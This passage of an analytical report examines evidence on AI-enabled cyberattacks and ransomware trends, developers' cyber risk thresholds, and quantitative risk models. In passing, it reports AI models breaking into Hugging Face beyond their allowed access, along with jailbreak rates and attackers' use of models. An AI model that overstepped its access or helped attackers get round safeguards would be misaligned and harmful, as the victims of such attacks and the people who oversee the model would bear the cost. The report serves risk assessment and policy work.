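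Defenders' use of AI may also have contributed to the rise. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited about one in 431 of those disclosed that year. If that share stayed constant, more disclosures would lead to more exploited flaws even if no attacker used AI. For example, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

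According to Greig, Google's analysts call it "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on published flaws than to look for new ones. The analysts didn't observe AI in each of the 141 cases. The number of flaws also doesn't measure the number of victims, since attackers may use one flaw against a single ministry and another against 10,000 websites.

### Ransomware and what victims pay

Verizon found ransomware in 48% of the breaches in its 2026 report, up from 44% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security, so ransomware grew faster than other kinds of breach in Verizon's records. These figures don't show how often organisations are attacked, because nobody knows how many organisations Verizon's contributors would have heard from if those organisations had been breached.

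Surveys of security staff can give inflated attack rates. In CrowdStrike's *State of Ransomware Survey*, 78% of 1,100 security leaders said ransomware had hit their organisation in the past year, which is implausibly high for organisations in general. People whose organisations were attacked may be more likely to respond, and some may count attacks that their defences stopped.

Other surveys cover only victims, so they can't measure how common attacks are. Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the security company Semperis of 1,200 professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful attack. A third company, Proofpoint, published its findings in the *2026 AI-Era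 Ransomware Report* (2026). The three surveys disagree widely even on how many victims paid.

| Source | Share of victims that paid |
|---|---|
| Verizon | 31% |
| Sophos | 48% |
| Proofpoint | 54% |
| Semperis | 59% |

The highest share of victims paying is nearly twice the lowest, probably because the samples contain different kinds of victims. The periods also differ somewhat, but not by enough to explain the gap. Comparing Verizon's figure for one year with Semperis's for the next would therefore show a large increase in payments that may never have happened. Changes within one company's series are more informative, and Verizon and Sophos both found that a smaller share of victims now pay.

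### Whether victims are getting smaller

Sophos's figures may also reflect a change in the mix of victims. The median ransom demand was $2 million in its 2024 survey, $1.32 million in 2025 and $698,000 in 2026, according to SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026). The median payment fell 23% in 2026, from $1 million to $769,000, although SecureWorld's summary gives the drop as 62%.

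If gangs were attacking smaller organisations, we would expect smaller demands, and this alone can sharply lower the median. Suppose a gang demands $2 million from each of three manufacturers and $100,000 from each of two clinics. The median demand is $2 million. If the gang then demands $100,000 from each of two more clinics, the median falls to $100,000, even though it still demands $2 million from each manufacturer.

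But gangs may also be demanding less from the same kinds of victims because fewer of them pay. Two-thirds of the victims in the 2026 survey restored encrypted data from backups, up from 54% a year earlier, and a victim with a working backup has less reason to pay for a decryption key. Sophos would have to compare demands on organisations of the same size to separate the two explanations. The median payment is higher than the median demand, which suggests the organisations that paid were often among those facing larger demands. This is some evidence that gangs still earn most of their money from substantial companies.

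In Verizon's data, breaches involving a third party, such as a supplier, rose by 60% and now make up nearly half the total. A small organisation can become a victim this way without any criminal choosing it. If a clinic stores its records with a software provider, attackers who want all the provider's records could take the clinic's too, and they don't need AI to make the clinic worth their time.

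Bob McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, told a conference in November 2026 that ransomware had been "pretty stagnant and boring" for two years. *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reports his view that gangs had mostly used AI to work faster within the same business model. Some gangs, however, have chatbots conduct the first stage of negotiations. This could make small victims more worthwhile to attack, because the cost of negotiating is one of the main reasons gangs ignore them. McArdle expects much larger changes in 2027, including more gangs.

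### How attacks could rise without AI

Verizon found that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches. That figure covers every breach that began with an exploited flaw, whether a person or an AI wrote the exploit, but the headline of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, links it to AI-assisted attacks. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame organisations' growing difficulty in keeping up with fixes more than AI.

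The timing of the data also weakens the case for AI as the cause. Verizon's data end in October 2025 and Sophos collected its survey responses by March 2026, before Mythos Preview or ARTEX appeared. Of the main data sets, only Google's extends past the spring, and it stops in August, when attackers were just starting to use ARTEX. If these tools have greatly increased the number of victims, most of the data would not show it yet.

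A single gang can also push up the totals. In late 2025 the CL0P ransomware gang used a zero-day in Oracle's business software to steal data from many organisations at once. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes this as the gang's fifth such campaign. In the first, in 2021, it reportedly paid a few hundred thousand dollars for an exploit, stole data from more than 100 organisations and persuaded perhaps a quarter of them to pay. Coveware, which helps companies respond to ransomware, estimates that the gang made tens of millions of dollars. One purchased exploit and a plan nearly five years old can therefore add hundreds of names to leak sites in a single quarter, which an analyst might mistake for the effect of automation.

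Ordinary weaknesses also give attackers plenty of opportunities. According to Sophos's *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 67% of the 661 cases handled by the company's own investigators began with a problem such as a stolen password or badly managed account. In 59% of cases, the system didn't require a second proof of identity. Nearly all the victims with stolen passwords had this check on some systems but not all, a gap that attackers can exploit with or without an AI model.

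AI may still have played a part, since it could make it less work to try stolen passwords on thousands of systems until one accepts them. Explaining how attackers got in and explaining the number of attacks therefore require separate evidence.

### Two figures above 80%

Two widely reported statistics seem to provide that evidence. The first comes from Semperis, which linked AI to ransomware attacks on 84% of the victims it surveyed in nine countries, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*.

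The headline presents a share of victims as a share of attacks. The two can differ because many victims were attacked more than once. Pogorelec reports that 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If every organisation had suffered two attacks, and 84% of the organisations linked AI to only one, AI would have been linked to 42% of attacks. The respondents also had little means of knowing whether an attacker had used AI. Even Bitdefender's specialists couldn't be certain that the 3AM attacker had used a model, and an IT manager who received an unusually well-written email can only guess. Semperis sells protection against this kind of attack, which is another reason for caution.

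Proofpoint's figure has the same weakness. The company writes that 65% of victims "confirmed" that AI made the attack more effective. The title of Palmer (2026), *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, more accurately uses "say". Victims can say how bad an attack was, but they can't compare it with the attack the same gang would have carried out without AI.

The second statistic is much less reliable. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. They examined 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" gangs. Their table lists eight such gangs, whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272. So they counted every attack by a gang they considered AI-enabled, whether or not it had used AI in that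 attack.

The result therefore depends on which gangs get the label. LockBit alone accounts for 815 attacks, and removing it would cut the share to 52%. If only Funksec deserved the label, the share would be under 3%. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but both date from 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and spread through ordinary programmed instructions.

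The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, called the paper "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He also said that incident responders' data still showed the familiar weaknesses, according to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper later in 2025. Siegel said that he and his co-authors were revising it, and that its main points were that AI use was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which funded the collaboration and had two MIT professors on its board, according to Techzine's *Report on AI driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

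Even an accurate count of attacks involving AI would not show how many attacks AI had caused. Suppose gangs carry out 100 attacks a year without AI, then all of them adopt it and carry out 120. If nothing else has changed, AI was involved in all 120 attacks but caused only 20 of them, or 17%. Judging the increase in risk requires knowing the share AI caused, which means comparing the attacks that happened with those that would have happened without AI.

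### Data that would settle it

Insurers are well placed to measure how common attacks are because they know how many customers they have and how many make a claim. An insurer could publish ransomware claims per 1,000 policies for each size of business and follow the same customers over time. If 1% of small firms made a claim in one year and 1.5% in the next, the insurer would need about 7,700 such firms in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a large insurer should have that many. It would also have to allow for changes in its own rules, since requiring companies to install better defences to get a policy makes them less typical victims.

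Comparing claims from large and small firms would help to separate AI from other causes. Slow patching should harm both alike, but if the neglected-targets argument is right, claims should rise proportionally more among small firms. Such a rise would not prove that AI was responsible, because criminals might have moved to small firms as big companies improved their backups. The evidence for AI would be stronger if the rise came soon after a tool such as ARTEX spread and was greatest in the side systems that ARTEX is good at entering.

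Incident responders could also record how long the fix had been available when the attacker got in. If AI is exposing organisations that used to update in time, a growing share of victims should have been only days or a few weeks late in installing the fix. If most are still a year late, slow updating is still enough to explain the attacks.

The price of access would provide a check that doesn't rely on victims. McArdle expects tools like ARTEX to reduce the value of what initial access brokers sell, because gangs will be able to break in themselves. A sustained fall in prices for access to similar companies would suggest break-ins had become easier, though brokers might also charge less because fewer victims were paying ransoms.

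Insurance and company records are little use for tracking attacks on private individuals. Governments would have to ask households in their regular crime surveys whether anyone had threatened to publish their messages or photos, what the person demanded, and whether the victim paid.

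## The thresholds that developers and governments have set

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can measure the harm it causes. Many use written thresholds to decide, and promise that if a model crosses one, they will add safeguards, limit access or hold the model back until it is safer. One goal of a 2024 summit in Seoul was to define the point at which the risks from frontier models become severe. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the thresholds that companies have written for themselves. It reports that nobody has yet produced a generally accepted set.

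### Capability and risk

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as automating a whole intrusion, while a risk threshold is based on how much harm is likely, given the attackers, defences and safeguards.

Suppose a model without safeguards would create a 1% chance per year of an attack that costs $10 billion, which is an expected harm of $100 million a year. If safeguards stop nine in ten such attacks, the expected harm falls to $10 million a year. A risk threshold of $50 million a year would therefore allow the model only with safeguards. A capability threshold would give the same result with or without safeguards, because the model can do the same things in both cases.

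Companies mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before releasing it. To estimate harm, they would also need to know how many attackers will try to use the model, whom they will attack and how well their targets can defend themselves.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) argue that a company should first set a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It can then choose the abilities that would show a model is approaching that limit. They scored twelve developers' policies, and all twelve got less than 25% for defining a risk tolerance. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much harm these companies consider acceptable.

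The names of the thresholds can be misleading. Meta's "risk thresholds" and OpenAI's "risk tiers" mainly describe what a model can do.

### The companies' cyber thresholds

The table gives the main cyber thresholds. Jackson and colleagues recorded the wording shown for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in January 2026, and those companies may have revised it since.

| Threshold | Attacker assumed | Ability and target |
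|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | None named | Removes obstacles to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | None named; the model needs at most a general goal | Builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
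| Anthropic | – | No cyber threshold in its current scaling policy |
| Google DeepMind | None named | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | None named | Automates a whole attack on a fully patched company network |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | None named | Finds and exploits zero-days in popular, well-protected software that would take experts a month or more to find |
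| Meta, Cyber 3 | None named | Runs long scams that do widespread economic damage to people or companies |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Helps with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or an expert with ample resources | Helps the beginner exploit major flaws, or the expert attack hardened targets in new ways |
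| Amazon | Moderate skill, roughly that of an undergraduate | Finds new, high-value flaws and automates their exploitation |

Crossing a threshold doesn't usually oblige a company to abandon the model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards while still in development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. For the other companies, crossing a threshold generally brings extra scrutiny, safeguards or both, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Jackson and colleagues found that the safeguards vary widely. Some companies mainly limit who can use a model and protect its parameters from theft, while others rely more on testing, monitoring, or training the model to refuse.

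### The few numbers

Meta's month of expert work is the only number in the table, and it is far beyond what the public tests measure. A team of four would work about 640 hours in a month, while the longest of AISI's puzzles takes an expert 12 hours. A flaw's age also does not show how much work it takes to find. A team that had looked in the right place might have found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in a week.

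Magic, a small company that develops AI for programming, proposed a threshold for models that make it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. AISI's simulated networks allow a rough comparison. An expert's 20 hours on the easier network would cost about 8.6 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. But if Zero Energy took the expert 24 hours, the ratio would be 10.3, so whether a model meets a numerical threshold can depend on an estimate of the expert's time that nobody has checked.

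Magic also describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. The model crosses the threshold if this person has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attempts on a network like Zero Energy, so the budget is no longer much of a constraint. It is uncertain how well the model would do against a real power or water system, and what "substantial" means.

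An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on important cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped this test, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why. The GTG-1002 spies may already have gained that much from Claude in 2025, since rough estimates suggest it let them handle two to ten times as many targets. A twofold threshold would therefore probably have given an early warning, but a model could also have crossed it easily by helping with ordinary programming.

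xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, measures harm. It defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or a cyberterrorist attack on critical infrastructure. However, xAI doesn't say how likely such an event would have to be. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the definition wouldn't tell xAI whether to release it. When Jackson and colleagues checked, the company had no cyber threshold and relied on a "basic refusal policy" to prevent misuse.

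### What OpenAI did when its models crossed the lines

OpenAI has the fullest public record of crossing its own cyber thresholds. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as if every new model could reach its High threshold. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating.

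On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which was still in development, had reached the Critical threshold. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company responded immediately by pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and by monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training.

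Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This kind of training rewards a model for good results. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. The safeguards also included monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. But OpenAI was also responding to the accident in which other models had broken into Hugging Face, so it might have paused training even without the threshold.

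OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical on September 1, after it had built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI released the model two days later but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

Reaching the highest level therefore delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. OpenAI could go ahead because its framework allows the release of a Critical model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether they do. In tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other safeguards would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve.

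The framework also has no level above Critical, so no higher threshold exists to reflect improvements such as GPT-6.2 Astra solving Zero Energy for less than half of what GPT-6 Astra cost. In August OpenAI began rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reports that in late September the company was still working out how to codify its new practices. OpenAI wants to require a structured argument, backed by evidence, before any large reinforcement learning run continues. Such an argument could reflect differences between two Critical models.

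### Anthropic's different approach

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their users, and the automation of research, but none for cyberattacks. The May 2025 version did mention the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and now covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which responds to California's law. Jackson and colleagues note that this framework sorts cyber risks into tiers and considers how new, persistent and automated an attack is.

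Anthropic nevertheless withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. A company can be cautious without a threshold, but outsiders then have no promise to hold it to and can't predict what it will do with its next model.

The rewrite also weakened the commitments tied to Anthropic's thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't follow those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. That worry is reasonable when open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months. But under the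 new policy, a competitor's behaviour can justify a risk that the old policy would not have allowed.

### Thresholds in law

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk-management framework that meets certain standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the public summary of its EU framework, lists cyber offence as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI describes the danger as "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which AI might enable by making it easier to become an attacker or by increasing the damage an attacker can do.

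California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Secure Privacy, they must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

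Stelling and colleagues point out that the fines cover violations of a company's own framework, and that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. It is much harder to prove in court that a developer broke a promise to act on "significant" risks than a promise to act when a model can break into a fully patched network.

OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with SB 53. The framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". Like xAI's definition, this describes an outcome without giving the probability at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

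The US government's most forceful action relied on neither of these laws. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on that framework in early November. Outsiders therefore can't tell what would make the government object to a model.

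SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that when Anthropic put its Fable 5 model back into use worldwide, it explained that it sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses, low-risk dual uses and harmless uses. Dual uses are those that could serve either attackers or defenders. The company also proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards, and hopes it will let developers and governments discuss these risks in the same terms. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it offers more than is already widely available or materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack takes. A jailbreak that makes ordinary attacks much easier could therefore count as severe. But the scale rates the failure of safeguards, so it doesn't cover an open-weight model that has none.

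### The Berkeley criticisms

Jackson and colleagues object to words such as "meaningful", "material" and "reasonably" because companies can decide afterwards what the words meant. Vague wording mattered for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical although Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Anyone who took "hardened" to mean the best available protection might have rated Astra only High. Meta's wording is better here because it specifies protections, such as installing all fixes and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

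The Berkeley group also criticises yes-or-no cut-offs, which treat a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as dangerous. It would prefer companies to estimate probabilities using statistical models called Bayesian networks. Companies must still make a yes-or-no decision about whether to release a model, so the criticism applies more to what they do before then, when a model that is probably below a threshold may still need some of the safeguards. OpenAI partly addresses this by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out.

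Another weakness is that many companies compare a new model with existing AI rather than with what attackers could do without AI, so small increases can add up to a large one that no single comparison reveals. Thresholds are also often unclear about whether they apply to the model by itself or to the model used by a particular kind of attacker. OpenAI's High and Critical levels, for example, do not specify a type of attacker. A company that tested only with beginners might miss what an expert could do with the same model.

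Finally, the group thinks companies pay too much attention to new and spectacular attacks. In January 2026 it considered a fully automated break-in at a well-protected, fully patched organisation unlikely. Zero Energy has since made such a break-in look much closer, even allowing for the models' accidental head start, so the companies were right to prepare for it. But stolen passwords and unpatched systems still cause a large share of real break-ins, and a threshold that ignores them may miss most of the harm.

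Stelling and colleagues gave companies overall scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best policy among its competitors on every point would have scored 54%, which suggests that companies could improve without waiting for better science. The scores measure written promises in 2025, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse. Anthropic has since replaced its policy.

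### Many cheap attacks on weak targets

If criminals used a model to break into 10,000 clinics, schools and small firms through known flaws and weak passwords, and each victim lost $150,000, the total damage would be $1.5 billion. That is more than xAI's figure for a catastrophe, yet most of the thresholds would not clearly cover these attacks.

| Threshold | Would these attacks cross it? |
|---|---|
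| OpenAI, High | Probably, if the model made attacks on this scale possible |
| OpenAI, Critical | No, because the targets are not hardened |
| Google DeepMind | Only if "high-impact" can describe the attacks as a group |
| Meta, Cyber 1 and 2 | No, because both assume good defences |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | No, because these are break-ins, but it would cover mass scams |
| Microsoft, High | Only if the attacks count as "highly disruptive or destructive" |
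| Microsoft, Critical | Possibly, if beginners were exploiting major flaws |
| Amazon | No, because the flaws are already known |
| Magic | No, unless the victims include critical infrastructure |
| xAI's harm figure | No, unless they form one cyberterrorist attack on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI's harm figure for legal compliance | No, because each break-in is a separate incident |

OpenAI's High level fits the case best because it concerns scale. The governance framework's middle tier is defined in much the same way, and one of its examples is the ability to "automate and scale the volume of existing cyberattacks". However, the framework's lowest tier includes help with "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" that use known methods. The difference seems to be whether the model only assists with a campaign or removes the obstacle that had kept it small. That could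 be hard to judge in practice, because the 3AM attacker needed only some help with network settings to get from one school to others.

OpenAI has treated models as High since February 2026, and the next level concerns hardened systems. A new model that made attacks on clinics ten times cheaper, but was no better at breaking into banks, would cross no further threshold. The company monitors how people use its models after release and can add safeguards in response, so it might still notice the attacks, but only after some clinics had been hit.

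The requirement for a single incident has a similar effect. The ConnectWise attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations through one supplier, and a regulator might reasonably treat that as one incident. Ten thousand unconnected gangs, each using the same model against one clinic, could do as much damage without any single incident reaching the threshold.

Some thresholds do cover poorly defended targets. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, includes attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" if they could cause "critical damage". Meta's Cyber 3 covers scams against individuals, with no requirement that the victims be well defended. It assumes that AI can find victims, win their trust over a long period and move their money, all for much less than criminals charge one another for these services. Under the neglected-targets argument, similar work would have to become cheap before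 small victims were worth extorting. Meta could extend this approach to blackmail and ransomware by asking how much it costs to attack an ordinary victim and collect the money.

Better wording would not affect developers that have published no framework. When Jackson and colleagues checked, Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, had promised a framework but not published one. DeepSeek, whose cheap models are popular with ARTEX attackers, had done neither.

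## How to judge when an increase in risk is intolerable

Setting a risk threshold requires estimating the harm attackers would do with and without a model, and then choosing a limit. Researchers have begun to make such estimates for cyberattacks, but the results are very rough. Choosing the limit also involves value judgements, which cannot be calculated.

### SaferAI's calculation

In December 2025 SaferAI published a method for estimating the expected harm from a particular kind of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* multiplies four numbers:

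expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One of its examples is ransomware gangs of about ten people that attack companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. The researchers start from roughly 700 ransomware affiliates and take 200 of them to be gangs of this size. They then keep only those that target such companies, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs. Each makes 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

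10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8m ≈ $102m a year

Ransoms average $165,000 per successful attack, counting victims who pay nothing, and recovery costs another $650,000. Victims therefore lose nearly five times what the criminals collect.

The inputs are very uncertain. SaferAI thinks there could be between one and 40 such gangs, and that range alone would put the yearly harm between $10 million and $410 million.

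The $102 million is a baseline estimate of the harm when attackers get no real help from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that such baselines rely on historical frequencies, past cases and expert review. The researchers then ask how each number would change if attackers had unrestricted access to a model that could complete certain tasks from two benchmarks, one made up of security puzzles and the other of flaws in real software.

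Nine security experts made estimates for the ransomware example, discussed them and then estimated again. Doing this for every scenario would have taken too long, so for the others the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. A computer then drew random values from all the estimated ranges thousands of times to calculate the average harm and how widely it might vary.

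### Nine scenarios

The table compares the estimated harm with the best models of October 2025 to the harm without useful AI.

| Attacker | Target and attack | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and mid-sized firms; phishing to redirect invoices | Rises most |
| One to three people | Data-rich organisations; theft and extortion using bought passwords | Rises |
| One to three people | Small and mid-sized firms; phishing for passwords to sell | Rises |
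| Gang of about ten | Banks, shops and telecoms; flooding their systems with traffic | Rises |
| Gang of about ten | Firms with revenue of $10m–$50m; ransomware | Rises |
| Gang of about ten | Firms with revenue of $250m–$1bn; ransomware | Falls |
| Strong state group | Regional electricity supplier; sabotage | Rises |
| Strong state group | Major electricity supplier; sabotage | Rises |
| Leading state's top unit | Weapons and aerospace company; espionage | Falls |

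Low-skill phishing rises most because the simulated experts thought models could already research recipients and write them personalised emails. Apart from that case, AI doesn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. In the ransomware scenarios, more gangs attack the smaller firms, while the number attacking large ones hardly changes. That fits the neglected-targets argument, although a firm with $10 million in revenue is much bigger than most clinics.

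SaferAI gives two reasons for the falls. The simulated experts thought the models of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which can lower an average even when the most likely value goes up. For quantities such as the number of gangs, SaferAI uses this formula:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the most likely number is 10 and the extremes are 1 and 40, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely number to 11 but narrows the range to between 8 and 14, the average drops to 11. It drops because the expert has excluded the numbers above 14, even though nothing about AI justifies excluding them.

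The falls therefore probably result from the method. An intelligence service that found AI a hindrance could stop using it, so AI is unlikely to reduce the harm the service does for long.

The estimated increases are uncertain too. For ransomware against the smaller firms, the simulated experts' most likely figure rises from $103 million a year with 2025 models to $196 million with a model that can do every benchmark task. But the middle 90% of results runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion for the 2025 models and from $30 million to $2.9 billion for the stronger model. A limit of $200 million would fall well inside both ranges. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. SaferAI advises against using its exact figures to make decisions.

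Part of the spread comes from a disagreement among the human experts that better benchmark scores can't settle. Some thought AI would bring in new gangs. Others replied that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware service is getting accepted. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin.

### Two rules that disagree

Even with perfect estimates, the choice of limit can decide which attacks count as intolerable. The figures below are illustrative.

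| | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small victims, before | 100 | 20 | 5% | $1m | $100m |
| Small victims, after | 150 | 60 | 6% | $0.5m | $270m |
| State attack, before | 5 | 2 | 10% | $1bn | $1bn |
| State attack, after | 5 | 2 | 12% | $1bn | $1.2bn |

Harm to small victims grows 2.7 times, an increase of $170 million. Harm from the state attack grows by only a fifth, but that is an increase of $200 million. A rule that harm must not double would therefore flag only the attacks on small victims, while a rule that harm must not rise by more than $180 million would flag only the state attack.

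*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Absolute terms work well for comparing total harm, but a rule based only on them would let a small problem grow many times over before anyone had to act, and a fast-growing problem may be easier to stop early. A regulator could set limits on both absolute and relative increases, and ignore any doubling that starts from a trivial amount.

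The $180 million rule is also sensitive to small errors in the estimates. If the attackers on small victims made 63 attempts each instead of 60, the increase would be about $184 million and the rule would flag them too. Nobody knows the number of attempts that precisely. A regulator would do better to estimate the probability that the increase exceeds the limit, and to begin some precautions while that is still in doubt.

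### Updating an estimate as evidence arrives

Jackson and colleagues propose doing this with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors that influence one another, with probabilities that describe how strongly. When new evidence changes one probability, a computer recalculates the others. SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks.

The Berkeley group uses phishing as its example. Its diagram connects factors such as a model's command of language and a company's email filter to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. The group doesn't calculate a final risk, but some of its evidence is enough for a small illustration. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in AI-personalised emails, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms.

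| 1,000 phishing emails | Share the filter stops | Emails that arrive | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% (assumed) | 100 | 12 |
| AI-personalised | 90% (assumed) | 100 | 54 |
| AI-personalised, with AI detection | 97.25% | About 28 | About 15 |

With these numbers, better detection cancels most of the attackers' gain. Real attackers would adapt their emails to the filter, so the third row probably overstates the benefit of detection.

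An analyst can also reason backwards. If 30% of the phishing emails that arrive are AI-personalised and an employee clicks on one, the chance that it was AI-personalised is about 66%:

(0.30 × 54%) ÷ (0.30 × 54% + 0.70 × 12%) ≈ 66%

This approach lets analysts see which assumption matters most and change it without starting again. Jackson and colleagues prefer it to the usual "high, medium, low" ratings, which are too coarse to show gradual improvement in models.

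But someone has to keep supplying the network with good data. Security companies may exaggerate the threats they sell protection against, and researchers have no standard way to convert a test score into a probability. Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. An industry group counted about four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020, but ChatGPT didn't exist for the first half of that period. The group also accepts that what counts as "intolerable" is a question for society, not for statistics.

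### Worms, a rare and severe case

Phishing is common enough that researchers can check their estimates against experience, but they can't do that with the most destructive attacks. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, examines one type of destructive attack, in which worms wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself.

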